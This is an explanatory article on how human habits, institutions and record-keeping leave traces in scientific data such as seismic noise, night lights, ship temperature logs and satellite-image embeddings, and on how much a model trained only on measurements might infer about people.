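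A third borehole, on an island, had no visible weekly pattern but still became slightly quieter during lockdown. Testing its data only for a weekly cycle would have missed this human signal. Two surface stations in the same gulf recorded about 25 times as much noise, mostly from wind and ocean swell, which hid any effect of the lockdown. As with a filtered weekly cycle, though, a long enough record might still reveal human activity.

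Keeping only the earthquakes and discarding the background still leaves a seven-day cycle in the data. Atef, Liu and Gao found that earthquake records for the western United States from 1963 to 2008 contain about 5% more earthquakes on Sundays than on weekdays. Vibrations from traffic and machinery hide small earthquakes during the working week.

The masking can be severe. In California's San Fernando Valley, *Detecting Urban Earthquakes with the San Fernando Valley Nodal Array* (2025) reports a median signal-to-noise ratio for earthquakes of 4.2 at night and 0.34 by day. Better detection methods, such as searching for the waveforms of known earthquakes, may help. In Auckland, van Wijk and colleagues used this method and found no more earthquakes during the lockdown than at other times, but they had only 35 in total, far too few to reveal a 5% difference.

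### Telephone cables that count cars

A single seismometer records the combined vibrations of everything within range. Fibre-optic sensing can separate the sources by turning an ordinary telecommunications cable into thousands of sensors. An instrument at one end sends laser pulses down the fibre, and the glass scatters a little of the light back. The return time shows where along the cable the light was scattered. If something shakes the ground there, the fibre stretches slightly and the returning light wave shifts. *Intelligent Travel Activity Monitoring* (2025) explains that even a footstep can cause such a shift.

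*City-scale dark fiber DAS measurements of infrastructure use during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Lindsey, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) describes measurements from a cable under Palo Alto, California, with a measurement point about every 8 metres. The cable detected more than 450,000 vehicles on one road in eight weeks and could measure their speed, size and direction. When the local lockdown began, the morning count there fell from about 11,000 to 5,500. Near Stanford Hospital, it stayed at around 2,000 for the next two weeks. A model with these data could learn that some places stay busy when others empty.

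The researchers counted vehicles by measuring how much the road sagged under them. The sagging stretches the fibre in a cable beside the road at frequencies between 0.1 and 1 Hz, where ocean waves usually dominate. This signal weakens with the square of the distance, so a distant seismometer would not detect it, but the roadside cable does. Filtering out everything above 1 Hz would therefore remove most of the cultural noise from this record but leave the signal from passing cars.

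Researchers are now trying to distinguish more finely between sources of vibration. *Distributed Acoustic Sensing for Urban Traffic Monitoring* (2026) uses 2.5 km of existing cable in Granada, Spain, to detect pedestrians, cars, trucks and buses. The researchers inspected the site in person to choose the best measurement points. *Distributed Acoustic Sensing for Urban Monitoring* (2026) cites research that used city cables to study rats, so a model would also have to identify which small disturbances came from people.

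### When a learner has no labels

The studies of lockdowns began with dates and places the researchers already knew. In *Low-frequency tremor-like episodes before the 2023 MW 7.8 Türkiye earthquake*, Zali, Martínez-Garzón and colleagues (2025) used an approach closer to that of a measurement-only model. They trained a neural network to compress and reconstruct daily seismic records from the area around the earthquake, and to group similar days without labels.

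The network found a group of days with repeated tremors at around 2 Hz, most lasting 3 to 22 minutes. At the station nearest the epicentre, the researchers counted 3,741 of these tremors in the six months before the earthquake. The tremors looked like a possible warning sign because their energy increased in proportion to their duration, as in many slow natural movements along faults, and they had no daily or weekly pattern to suggest that people were involved.

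The researchers then traced the vibrations to a place near the surface, where a map showed two cement plants and several quarries. According to local information, the plants run on demand, up to 24 hours a day, which explained why the vibrations followed no regular schedule. The network had separated a human signal from other vibrations, but nothing in its output showed that people had caused it.

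## What do night lights record about economies, governments and customs?

Human activity is easier to isolate in satellite images of land at night than in seismometer records, which mix traffic and quarrying with wind and surf. Few natural light sources are as bright as a town, and fewer still stay in the same place night after night. Once analysts have accounted for the Moon, clouds, fires and auroras, most of the remaining light is artificial.

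### Taking the Moon out of the picture

The main instrument is VIIRS (the Visible Infrared Imaging Radiometer Suite), which flies on American weather satellites. It passes over at about 1:30 a.m. local time and measures green to near-infrared light (500 to 900 nanometres). In *Satellite imagery reveals increasing volatility in human night-time activity*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) analysed Black Marble, NASA's processed dataset of daily VIIRS images.

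Astronomers can calculate exactly where the Moon is and how full it is, so NASA estimates how much moonlight each patch of ground reflects towards the satellite and subtracts it from the measurement. NASA also corrects for the atmosphere. Clouds are harder to correct for because the light they block can't be recovered, so NASA flags cloudy nights and analysts discard them. NASA also flags snow, which reflects more lamplight upwards and can make a city look brighter even when no extra lights are on.

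The satellite's angle of view also matters, because different walls and windows are visible from one side of a city than from overhead. Li and colleagues therefore compared observations taken from similar angles. They also ignored very small changes, which could come from airglow, a faint natural light in the upper atmosphere.

Before VIIRS, researchers relied on US Air Force satellites that were built to photograph moonlit clouds but also recorded city lights. *Measuring Economic Growth from Outer Space* (Henderson, Storeygard and Weil, 2012) describes how government scientists turned those images into yearly maps. They removed nights in the bright half of the lunar cycle, summer nights when the sun set late, auroras, forest fires and clouds, which left an average of 39 usable nights a year. The maps give brightness as a whole number from 0 to 63. Nobody recorded the sensor's sensitivity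 settings, so the same number can represent different amounts of light in different years.

Night-light processing removes the natural signal and keeps the human one, the opposite of what solar physicists would like to do with tree rings. The processed data is therefore a very poor choice for a developer who wants measurements without people, although the unprocessed images contain the same cities.

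### Is the world 34% brighter, or 16%?

Li and colleagues studied 1.16 million daily images from 2014 to 2022. They divided the land into cells about 500 metres across and fitted each cell's brightness with a curve that had a seasonal cycle and a trend. They counted fourteen unusual observations in a row as an abrupt change, and a statistically significant trend between two abrupt changes as a gradual change. The method leaves out anything that returns to normal within about a month.

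Increases in light added up to 34% of what the world emitted at the start of 2014, and decreases added up to 18%, so the world became 16% brighter overall.

The 34% also depends on how often the satellite takes measurements. If a district loses its lights for three months and then regains them, frequent measurements add to both the recorded increases and the recorded decreases, but a comparison of only 2014 and 2022 shows no change.

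The study also reports an average of 6.6 "distinct shifts" at each place that changed, which probably makes the lights sound more erratic than they were. The underlying total adds up the area that changed in each year, so a suburb that brightened steadily for nine years seems to count nine times. Gradual changes make up about nine-tenths of the total, and 80% of the places with abrupt changes had them in only one year.

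Places dim for different reasons. Light fell by 33% in France, 22% in the United Kingdom and 21% in the Netherlands, which Li and colleagues attribute to LED lamps, energy saving and measures against light pollution. It fell by more than 26% in Venezuela because the economy and infrastructure were collapsing. In 2022, cities in southern Ukraine dimmed at different times as the war progressed, while France and Belgium dimmed as they saved energy during the crisis that followed the invasion. Oil producers burning off less unwanted gas accounted for 46% of abrupt dimming, more than any other cause.

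Two analysts separately examined a random sample of the changes to identify these causes, and a senior colleague settled any disagreements. They used detailed daytime images, databases of armed conflicts, hurricane records, news reports and social media. The satellite detected the changes, but much of the evidence for their causes came from sources other than images.

France and Venezuela lost similar shares of their night-time light, but a measurement-only model might still detect a difference in how they lost it. Li and colleagues say that large fluctuations often indicate conflict or an unreliable power supply, while deliberate dimming tends to be steadier. That would help the model separate orderly changes from disorderly ones, but not tell whether a policy was meant to protect the night sky or to save money.

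### Ramadan in Cairo

Most holidays are too short for that method to detect, but they show up clearly in the daily images. When scientists tested an early version of the daily data, they noticed that Cairo had been much brighter than usual for part of 2012. According to NASA, they were unsure whether this was an error in the data or a real signal. The bright period turned out to be Ramadan, the month when Muslims fast during the day and move many meals, markets and social visits to the night.

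*Holiday in Lights* (Román and Stokes, 2015) followed this up and found that, over three years, Cairo's bright period came earlier each year, in step with the Islamic calendar, whose twelve lunar months are about 11 days shorter than a solar year. Stokes told reporters that Tel Aviv's brightness didn't change during Ramadan, according to the Earth and space science magazine Eos. Tel Aviv is only about 400 kilometres from Cairo and has the same phases of the Moon, so it should have brightened too if the processing had failed to remove some of the moonlight.

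Light in Saudi cities such as Riyadh and Jeddah rose by about 60 to 100% during Ramadan. It rose far less in Turkish cities, and parts of Syria, Iraq and Lebanon had no increase or became somewhat dimmer, possibly because of war or an unstable electricity supply. So people may be observing Ramadan even where light doesn't increase, just as a city may have a weekend even if its NO2 has no weekly cycle.

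The researchers also examined 70 American cities in 2012 and 2013. From the day after Thanksgiving until New Year's Day, lights were 30 to 50% brighter in most suburbs and 20 to 30% brighter in city centres. Stokes points out that suburbs have more yards and single-family homes, and so more room for decorations. The study had to leave out cities with snow, including New York.

A model could learn much of this without a calendar. It could find that some cities brighten at the same point in every solar year and others about every 354 days, which is twelve lunar months. From the unprocessed images, it could also detect that each of Cairo's bright months begins near a new moon. Correcting for moonlight removes that evidence, but the model could still count the nights from one bright month to the next. It could then map where people keep each custom, but nothing in the images would identify either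 as religious.

Román and Stokes also sorted Cairo's neighbourhoods into social groups, for which they needed records of voting patterns, literacy and access to public sanitation. Some of the poorest and most devout areas hardly brightened during Ramadan, but light use rose sharply in every group during Eid al-Fitr, the festival at the end of the month.

The increase at Eid shows that people in those areas had lamps and electricity to spare for a few nights, but not why they left them off for the rest of Ramadan. NASA's account mentions "cultural or financial reasons", and a few bright nights cost much less than thirty. Even with the voting and literacy records, the researchers couldn't tell whether people were being devout or saving money. A model given only the light data could detect that some districts brighten for the whole month and others only at the end of it.

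### How well does light track income?

People who earn more tend to use more light, and economists have used this to estimate economic growth where official statistics are poor. Henderson and colleagues compared light in 188 countries from 1992 to 2008 with gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces in a year.

When true income grows by 1%, night light is estimated to grow by just over 1%. But when light grows by 1%, the best prediction is that GDP has grown by only about 0.3%.

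These figures look inconsistent, but they answer different questions. Light also changes for reasons unrelated to income, so anyone predicting GDP from light should discount part of every change. If β is the elasticity of light with respect to income, the best prediction multiplies the growth in light by

ψ = (1/β) × β²σ_y² / (β²σ_y² + σ_x²)

Here σ_y² is the variance of true income growth across countries, and σ_x² is the variance of changes in light unrelated to income. For growth over about 13 years in low- and middle-income countries, the researchers estimate β = 1.15, σ_y² = 0.054 and σ_x² = 0.128. The formula then gives 0.31, close to the 0.33 they measured directly. If light had no noise (σ_x² = 0), the formula would give 0.87.

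The 0.3 elasticity is more certain than β, because the researchers had to assume how accurate official growth figures are in countries with better statistics to estimate β. It is 1.03 if those figures are perfect and 1.72 if 40% of their variance is error.

After the researchers removed each country's average and each year's average, light explained about 21% of the remaining variation in GDP. If the errors follow a bell curve, that is roughly 0.17 bits of information per country per year. This isn't much, but it can still improve on bad statistics. For 30 countries with very weak statistical offices, Henderson and colleagues gave light and official figures roughly equal weight. Four of them show how much difference this can make:

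| Country | Official growth per year | Growth predicted from light | Combined estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myanmar | 10.0% | 3.3% | 6.5% |
| The Gambia | 3.8% | 3.7% | 3.8% |
| Haiti | −0.3% | 2.7% | 1.3% |
| Burundi | −0.7% | 2.9% | 1.1% |

Satellites also measure light in places that have no GDP figures. They detected none around Ilakaka, a truck stop in southern Madagascar, up to 1998. Late that year, people found sapphires and rubies nearby, and over the next five years a lit town appeared. The images alone would show the new town, but not that people had come for the gems.

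Light is much worse for comparing how rich two countries are. Bangladesh is on average more than twice as bright as Canada because it has far more people per square kilometre, even though income per person in Canada was about 34 times as high. Without a census, a model would have trouble distinguishing a crowded poor place from a sparsely populated rich one, though features it learned from daytime images might help. It could still detect that one region's light was growing faster than another's, but it would need at least some GDP figures to convert that into income.

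### When the lamps change and incomes don't

The main objection to using light this way is that light can change when income doesn't. France's economy grew between 2014 and 2022 while its light fell by a third. Someone who applied the 0.3 elasticity to that fall would conclude that French GDP had shrunk by about 11%.

Pedestrians may not notice part of the fall. White LEDs emit some blue light at wavelengths too short for VIIRS to detect. If a town replaces orange sodium lamps with white LEDs, the satellite can record a drop in light even though the pavement looks as bright as before. Li and colleagues conclude that simple correlations between light and GDP may be misleading, especially where technology or policy is changing quickly.

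Henderson and colleagues anticipated some of this. They compared growth rather than levels, so a country doesn't look richer because it has always lit its roads generously. They also gave each year its own average, which absorbs anything that affects every country equally, such as a new satellite or a worldwide improvement in lamps. In another version, they also gave each country its own steady trend, which lowered the elasticity from 0.28 to 0.18 for the world, but only from 0.31 to 0.27 for low- and middle-income countries.

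These methods work when lighting habits are stable, change steadily or change everywhere together. They can't account for a single country suddenly switching off its street lamps after midnight. The data also end in 2008, before most cities installed LEDs. So the elasticity is probably a better guide to Burundi in the 1990s than to France in the 2020s.

A model with records of night light, NO2 and ground vibrations could distinguish Venezuela's dimming from France's better than a model with light alone. When an economy collapses, traffic and exhaust fumes should fall along with the light, reducing both vibrations and NO2, whereas new street lamps barely affect either.

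### Borders that appear as edges

In Europe, the dimming that Li and colleagues measured closely follows national borders. Pinkovskiy (2013), in *Economic Discontinuities at Borders*, looked for abrupt changes in light at borders worldwide by comparing narrow strips of land on either side. On average, light per person jumps by about 50% from the poorer country to the richer one. The true jump is probably larger, because light spreads in these images, so a bright country brightens the edge of a dark neighbour. Los Angeles, for example, appears to light up the Pacific as far as 50 kilometres from the shore.

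A gap like that could be centuries old, so changes in light are better evidence of what is happening now. In *Growth discontinuities at borders* (2017), Pinkovskiy finds that the growth of light per person also jumps at the border between a slower-growing country and a faster-growing one. Differences in terrain and climate don't explain these jumps. Ruthenia, at the western tip of Ukraine, belonged to Hungary for almost four centuries and joined Soviet Ukraine only after the Second World War. Between 1992 and 2000 it grew dimmer, like the rest of Ukraine, while neighbouring parts of Hungary, Slovakia and Romania grew brighter.

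Calculating the 50% figure requires a map of the borders, a census, and GDP figures to identify the richer side. Detecting the jumps in growth requires less data. Pinkovskiy got similar results without dividing by population, so a model could search the images for lines where the trend in light suddenly changes. Many of these lines would be borders, though some might only mark the edge of a power grid or an oil field. Dimmer light is another hint of a border, since Bonadio, Brülhart and Rais (2024) report that lights near land borders are on average 18% less intense.

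The reasoning is similar to that for Milan's clock change. Hundreds of towns on one side of a line change together, and towns a few kilometres away don't, so something must coordinate each side. Light data alone can't identify what it is. Pinkovskiy's best candidate is the rule of law, but the evidence is only a correlation with World Bank ratings. The same article notes that Michalopoulos and Papaioannou found no jump in economic activity at African borders that divide an ethnic group, which suggests that local institutions matter more there than national ones.

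### Catching a government that exaggerates

Governments like to report strong growth, and they can alter a GDP table much more easily than a satellite image. *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (Martínez, 2022) compares reported GDP with satellite images of night lights for 184 countries from 1992 to 2013. It separates autocracies from democracies using ratings from Freedom House, an organisation that scores political freedom.

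Autocracies report higher GDP growth than democracies for the same growth in night light. Martínez estimates that autocracies overstate their yearly growth by about 35%. In a summary of the study, the Becker Friedman Institute gives the example of a country that grows by 2% and reports 2.7%.

Even honest statistics could show this pattern if autocracies grew in ways that used less light. For instance, a steelworks adds more light than a software company with the same output. But the gap remains after Martínez allows for differences in economic structure and development. It is also larger when governments have more reason to exaggerate, which an earlier draft by Martínez says includes years of low growth and the run-up to elections. Martínez told the Harris School of Public Policy that the exaggeration is concentrated in public investment and government consumption. Trade figures, which outsiders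 can check, show little sign of it. Differences in industry mix would not easily explain all of these findings.

Democracies may overstate their growth too. A working paper by Ho Fai Chan and co-authors, which also compares night lights with official figures, finds that democratic governments gain support after over-reporting growth. An overstatement of about 1% goes with a 0.5% rise in the share of voters who intend to back them. If democracies do exaggerate, Martínez's 35% measures only how much more autocracies exaggerate.

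The exaggeration appears only when someone compares the light with the official figures. As with the shuffled readings and the list of their original order, two datasets can together reveal something that neither reveals alone. A model trained on both the light and the figures would learn that officials exaggerate more when they have a motive and nobody can check, which is much closer to psychology than a map of street lamps is. LawZero's scheme would record a GDP figure as a claim that somebody made. A developer who treated GDP figures as measurements would add human testimony, some of it false, to the training data.

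## What do the instruments and record-keeping give away?

Human habits affect street lighting, traffic and exhaust fumes, but not collisions between black holes. These collisions send out gravitational waves, tiny ripples in space that the Virgo detector near Pisa, Italy, can pick up from more than 100 million light years away. A record of these waves might therefore seem to contain no information about human behaviour.

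*The Virgo O3 run and the impact of the environment* (Acernese, Agathos and colleagues, 2022) describes a year of observations that began in April 2019. The record has gaps on Tuesday mornings, when Virgo's staff usually do maintenance, and during a planned break in October. It ends early, in March 2020, because of the pandemic.

An archive contains both the measured values, V, and the pattern of when, where and how someone measured, M. The information about people in the whole archive is

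I(V,M;H) = I(M;H) + I(V;H | M)

The last term is the information about human behaviour that the values add once the pattern is known. For gravitational waves it could be zero, but I(M;H) is still positive if people with different habits would have measured at different times.

Virgo collected usable data about 76% of the time. If every hour independently had a 24% chance of being missing, the probability of a particular hour of the week being missing ten weeks in a row would be about 1 in 1.6 million. Even with 168 hours in a week to check, chance would be a poor explanation for the same Tuesday morning hour being missing ten weeks in a row. Each missing hour would provide about 2 bits of evidence, while the imaginary seismic station provided 6 bits in a whole year.

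Virgo's buildings also contain seismometers, microphones and other sensors, which pick up noise from human activity. Between 1 and 5 Hz, the ground shakes most from 8 a.m. to 5 p.m. on working days, with a small dip at lunchtime. It was much quieter on Christmas Day and New Year's Day. Above 10 Hz, vibration peaks on Tuesday mornings, when lorries deliver liquid nitrogen. A developer who deleted the data from all these sensors would remove that peak, but the detector's own data would still have a gap on Tuesdays.

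### Where people choose to measure

In *Combining Statistical, Physical, and Historical Evidence to Improve Historical Sea-Surface Temperature Records*, Duo Chan (2021) reviews the history of more than 130 million sea temperatures that ships have recorded since the 1850s. Most came from merchants, soldiers and fishermen rather than scientists, so they follow the main shipping routes and rarely come from the Southern Ocean. Even if every temperature were deleted, the dates and coordinates would still show where ships went.

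Records of wild species have a similar bias. Most aren't instrument readings, but a developer could easily class them as natural science. The largest archive, the Global Biodiversity Information Facility (GBIF), held 3.1 billion records in July 2025. Hughes, Demirel and colleagues report in *Understanding the adequacy and representativeness of species distribution data* that places near major roads have more records for all groups of species.

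Rich countries also have better coverage. The United States supplies 26% of all reptile records but has under 5% of known reptile species. But coverage is only a rough guide to wealth. Less than 5% of Libya has any records, and the same is true of Greenland, which is mostly ice. South Korea's coverage rose from 26% to almost 100% in ten years, partly because national institutes digitised their collections.

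Bird records can also reflect differences in wealth within a city. In the 1930s, the Home Owners' Loan Corporation graded American neighbourhoods from A to D by how risky it considered lending there, a practice now called redlining. Poorer neighbourhoods and neighbourhoods of colour were more likely to get a C or D. According to Eos, the density of bird records is now more than twice as high in areas once graded A as in areas once graded D.

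In *Replication of “Historical redlining is associated with increasing geographical disparities”*, Bulla and Mikula reanalysed the data and still found the gap after allowing for greenery, climate and population density. But they couldn't reproduce the original claim that it had grown by 35.6% in twenty years, and they found that a coding error had duplicated some of the data. They estimate that A-graded areas had about 100% more records than D-graded ones in the early 2000s and about 350% more by 2020. These percentages make the gap look larger than it is, because D-graded areas had so few records. The absolute difference was close to zero until about 2010, and at most about 25 observations per square kilometre in 2020.

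The gap widened when smartphones spread and again during the pandemic. A model with only the bird records could map the neglected districts and date both changes. The records wouldn't show whether birdwatchers live in the richer districts, go there for the parks or feel unsafe elsewhere.

### When measurements stop or change

Governments run most long-term weather stations, and a government in trouble may stop running them. Schultz and Mankin (2018), in *Is Temperature Exogenous?*, found that countries in sub-Saharan Africa with more civil conflict tend to have fewer stations. When civil war broke out in the Central African Republic in December 2012, nine of its twelve stations in a global network stopped reporting within months. Schultz and Mankin asked the national weather service why, and the answers included "destroyed by war" (*The weather stations that monitor climate change are at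 risk*, 2019).

A model could infer that nine stations that stopped reporting together had a common cause, but that cause might not be a war. Many African stations seem to disappear at the turn of a decade because one major compilation of weather records comes out only every ten years. Other records ended after 1990, partly because the Soviet Union had collapsed and no longer supported weather observation in several regions. Satellite images of night lights might help a model tell whether a gap in the records came from a war or from a publishing schedule.

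The Second World War left a different trace in ocean records. Before the war, sailors mostly measured sea temperature by hauling up a bucket of water, which tends to cool on deck as some of it evaporates. During the war, most readings came from water ships took in to cool their engines, and heat from the engine room made those readings too high. British ships went back to buckets in August 1945, according to Skeptical Science. The average sea temperature then appeared to drop suddenly by about 0.3 °C.

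Sandford and Rayner (2026), in *Addressing the World War 2 Warm Anomaly in HadSST.4.2.0.0*, compare the average for 1941–45 with the midpoint between the averages for the five years before and the five years after. In the previous version of the UK Met Office's record, the war years were still 0.21 °C warmer than that midpoint after corrections. Chan and Huybers (2021), in *Correcting observational biases in sea surface temperature observations removes anomalous warmth*, had estimated that the true difference was between −0.01 and 0.18 °C.

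The Met Office record comes in 200 versions, each with different assumptions about the errors. Sandford and Rayner raised the minimum engine-room error for the war years from zero to 0.2 °C and corrected some Japanese readings. After this, the number of versions with too much wartime warmth fell from 106 to 31. There are few direct measurements of the error from before 1950, so they chose the new minimum partly because it gives the expected answer.

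A model could detect from temperature data that many ships had changed their methods at about the same time, but not that they were at war. Land temperatures have no matching warm period. Engine intakes also draw water from 5 to 15 metres down, where the temperature varies less between day and night. So a group of readings that is unusually warm and unusually steady probably came from engine rooms, even if they were logged as "bucket".

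People who copy the records leave traces too. Chan found that Japanese sea temperature readings dropped by about 0.35 °C in the 1930s compared with other readings nearby. Chan first suspected that the Japanese navy's new, larger ships were the cause, because a bucket has longer to cool on its way up to a higher deck. But a simulation showed that this would explain less than 0.1 °C of the drop. The readings also stayed too cold until the 1960s, although most of the large ships had sunk in the war.

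The main explanation, found in an American document, was that US Air Force staff had dropped everything after the decimal point when they digitised the Japanese logs. If the missing digits were evenly spread from 0 to 9, this lowered the average by 0.45 °C. A model could detect that these temperatures were all whole numbers, but it could not determine whose staff had truncated them.

### Favourite numbers

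A person who reads a dial by eye often has to choose between two numbers. In *Even and Odd Numbers*, Koeneman (1989) examined Chicago's high temperatures on 821 days in May between 1873 and 1977, all in the 70s Fahrenheit. Observers had recorded an even number on 474 days and an odd number on 347, which is more than four standard deviations from an equal split. Each reading provides about 0.017 bits of evidence for a preference for even numbers, roughly as much as one day at the imaginary station provides for the working week.

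Some recording habits are particular to individual observers. Daly, Gibson and colleagues (2007) studied rainfall records from American observers who dip a measuring stick into a gauge. At Cloverdale, Oregon, amounts ending in 0 or 5 hundredths of an inch appear three to six times as often as other amounts. At a station 20 kilometres away, the preference is slight. Purcell, Oklahoma, gets about 25% more rain than Watonga, in the same state, but both stations recorded about the same number of dry days, probably because the observer at Purcell ignored small amounts. A sudden change in habits like these could mean that a new observer had taken over.

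The original units of a measurement can be recovered even after someone converts them. In *Decoding the precision of historical temperature observations*, Rhines, Tingley and colleagues (2015) analysed 644 million daily temperatures, all archived in tenths of a degree Celsius. Each final digit should appear about 10% of the time, but 14% of the readings end in 0 and only 4% end in 5.

Many of these temperatures started as whole degrees Fahrenheit. For example, 32 °F becomes 0.0 °C, 33 °F becomes 0.6 °C and 34 °F becomes 1.1 °C. As the temperature rises one degree Fahrenheit at a time, the final digits in Celsius run 0, 6, 1, 7, 2, 8, 3, 9, 4 and then repeat, so none of these readings ends in 5.

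Rhines and colleagues inferred the original units and rounding of temperature records with a hidden Markov model, a statistical method that infers a sequence of hidden states from the data each state tends to produce. They found that observers in Mombasa, Kenya, used whole degrees Fahrenheit until a gap in the record, whole degrees Celsius from 1973, and tenths from 1982. A measurement-only model could learn to make the same inferences. The dates are evidence of an institution, because somebody probably changed the rules, but they don't show who or why.

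### A microwave oven at the telescope

From 1998, the Parkes radio telescope in Australia picked up brief bursts that astronomers called perytons. In each burst, the high frequencies arrived slightly before the low ones, as they do in radio pulses that have crossed the thin gas between the stars. The resemblance made some astronomers doubt the first fast radio burst, a type of flash that seems to come from other galaxies. But all 25 perytons in the scientific literature had occurred during office hours, mostly on weekdays.

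*Identifying the source of perytons at the Parkes radio telescope* (Petroff, Keane and colleagues, 2015) reports three more perytons in one week. Each coincided with radio emission at 2.3 to 2.5 GHz, a range that includes the frequency of microwave ovens. Emission in this range was much more common between 9 a.m. and 5 p.m.

The researchers then heated mugs of water in the site's microwave ovens. Letting the ovens finish didn't reliably produce perytons. But the telescope recorded three bright perytons at the exact moments when the researchers stopped the staff kitchen's oven by opening its door.

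The delay between a peryton's high and low frequencies indicates which oven somebody used. It is longer for perytons from the staff kitchen than for those from the visitors' centre. All five weekend perytons had the shorter delay, which makes sense because the staff kitchen is usually empty at weekends.

On 23 June 1998, the telescope recorded 16 perytons in seven minutes. Eight of the 15 intervals between them lasted almost exactly 22 seconds, the time the oven takes to switch its power off and on again at a reduced setting. Petroff and colleagues think somebody also opened the door several times, restarting the cycle.

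### Which choices can a developer scramble?

File formats contain human choices too. Virgo's slower sensors take one reading per second, and its fastest take up to 20,000. The second is a human unit, and 20,000 is a round number only to someone who counts in tens. davidad's octopuses would probably have chosen differently. Many of these choices are cheap to hide:

| Human choice | Cheap way to hide it | What remains |
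|---|---|---|
| Dates and clock times | Count from a random starting point | Gaps that recur every seven days |
| Units | Give each sensor a random scale and offset | Rounding steps |
| Rounding | Add random noise as wide as the largest step | Small amounts that observers never wrote down |
| Sampling rate | Resample at a lower, random rate | Daily and weekly patterns |
| File names and column order | Shuffle them | The choice of what to measure |

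Gaps and locations are harder to hide. A developer could cut Virgo's record into hour-long pieces and shuffle them, which would hide the gaps on Tuesdays. This would do little harm to the search for colliding black holes, because the signals Virgo detects from them are much shorter than an hour. But shuffling a climate record this way would destroy its seasonal pattern. Deleting coordinates would hide roads and shipping routes, but would also make it much harder for a model to learn how ocean currents move heat.

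### Do these choices reveal motives?

What people measure depends partly on what they care about, but it may reveal no more about their minds than traffic does. About 64% of GBIF's records are of birds, which may be because people like birds or because birds are easier to spot than spiders. A model would also need an estimate of how many spiders there are to infer that people were overlooking them.

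The preference for even and round numbers is a psychological tendency that a model could learn without any labels. It might help the model predict how a person will read a dial, but it would be little use for winning anyone's trust. The perytons can show when someone opened an oven door, but not whether that person wanted to stir the food or was too hungry to wait.

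## How much could a model infer about people, institutions and psychology?

An analyst who already knows about weekends can find them in a seismometer's record. It's harder to say what a trained model would pick up by itself, but researchers have checked this for models trained on satellite images. These models summarise the images of each patch of ground as a list of numbers called an embedding. To test whether embeddings contain information about income, for example, researchers use a simple predictor called a probe. They fit it to estimate income from the embeddings of places where they know the income, then test it on places they left out.

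The usual score is R², the share of the variation that the estimates account for. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always guesses the average scores 0.

### What a probe can find in satellite images

In 2016 Jean and colleagues mapped poverty by training a neural network to predict night lights from daytime satellite images, then using the features it had learned to estimate living standards. Rolf, Proctor and colleagues (2021), in *A generalizable and accessible approach to machine learning with global satellite imagery*, showed that useful features don't require training. They took small patches at random from satellite images of the United States, measured how closely each part of an image resembled each patch, and averaged the results. This gave 8,192 numbers for each image of about one square kilometre. A linear formula fitted to those numbers predicted population density (R² =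 0.72), house prices (0.52) and average income (0.45).

A neural network trained separately for each task scored only 0.04 higher on average, so the images may limit the score more than the method does. Rolf and colleagues presume that the unexplained half of the variation in income depends on things no satellite can observe, such as tax policies and school districts.

Newer models give similar results. Gong, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Earth Embeddings Reveal Diverse Urban Signals from Space*, tested three of them on neighbourhoods in six American metropolitan areas. Some of their R² scores were:

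| What the probe predicted | AlphaEarth | Prithvi | Clay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of people who drive to work alone | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Share who take public transport | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Violent crime | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| Household income | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| Petty crime | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| Share who cycle | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.07 |

The probes also predicted obesity, scoring 0.69 for AlphaEarth and 0.67 for Prithvi. Neighbourhoods with different obesity rates presumably have different streets, houses and amounts of greenery, which satellites can observe even though they can't measure anyone's weight.

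These scores are probably a bit high. Gong and colleagues divided the neighbourhoods at random, so many of the test neighbourhoods bordered ones the probe had already learned from. Pooling six cities also raises the scores, because a probe can do fairly well on public transport just by telling New York from Houston. Within Houston alone, the average score for travel was only about 0.15.

AlphaEarth did best, but it wasn't trained on measurements alone. *AlphaEarth Foundations* (Brown, Kazmierski and colleagues, 2025) lists its training data as satellite, radar and climate data, Wikipedia articles about particular places, and a land-cover map that people had annotated. Prithvi learned from satellite data, and Clay from satellite and elevation data, so they are a better guide to what measurements alone can provide. If the errors follow a bell curve, Prithvi's score for income amounts to about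 0.27 bits per neighbourhood.

Zheng, Higuera-Mendieta and colleagues (2026), in *A satellite foundation model for improved wealth monitoring*, first trained another model, Tempov, only on Landsat satellite images, using three million pairs that each showed one place at two different times. After they tuned it with household surveys from 34 African countries, it predicted wealth across the continent with an R² of 0.63. When they plotted the main patterns in its embeddings, cities, road networks and farmland stood out clearly from the natural background, although the model had been given no labels for roads. But they had chosen the training images from around 250,000 human settlements, so the selection itself contained information about where people live.

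Probes do worse in places they weren't trained on. *AEF-Econ* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested AlphaEarth across 36 Chinese cities. A linear probe scored 0.30 when transferred from one region to another, and 0.16 when transferred between cities of different economic rank. Adding population counts, night lights, shop and office locations, and written descriptions of neighbourhoods raised these scores to 0.85 and 0.69. Some of that gain is trivial, because a few of the predicted quantities came from the same sources as the added data.

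The further a variable is from anything physical, the less the images seem to help. According to *AlphaEarth Satellite Embeddings for Modelling Climate Sensitive Diseases Towards Global Health Resilience* (2026), adding embeddings to a prediction of childhood respiratory infections in 11 countries raised R² only from 0.157 to 0.206. But some legal facts are easier to predict than this pattern suggests. *Geospatial Foundation Models Capture Health-Relevant Dimensions of Place* (2026) reports correlations of 0.42 to 0.61 between model outputs and the share of American households that rent, probably because satellite images show blocks of flats, where renting is more common.

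Researchers don't seem to have published comparable tests of weather or seismic models. The closest example is the network that grouped seismic records from before the 2023 earthquake in Türkiye. It picked out signals from the cement plants but didn't identify what produced them.

### The probe supplies the meaning

Rolf and colleagues fitted a probe to 8,192 random image patches, and it predicts house prices about as well as many trained models predict anything about a neighbourhood. The idea of a price, and the fact that some places have high ones, came entirely from the labels used to fit the probe. A good score therefore shows that the information is present and easy to extract, but not that the model has a concept of money.

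Google's *Earth AI* (2025) illustrates this with a general method. It summarises each American census tract (an area of a few thousand people) with 640 numbers from AlphaEarth, combines them with a second set of embeddings about population, and fits decision trees to whatever the user wants to predict. To estimate residents' health instead of disaster risk, the user keeps the same inputs and changes only the labels.

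Without that column, a model might still arrange places along a line from forest to dense city, because this helps it predict the next image. It might even arrange the built-up places in an order that closely matches wealth. Zheng and colleagues found that this kind of order carries over well to countries whose surveys Tempov had never used, though the absolute level of wealth doesn't. But without labels, nothing in the embedding would mark one end of the line as rich or show that the line was related to owning things.

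### Does predicting people require a model of their minds?

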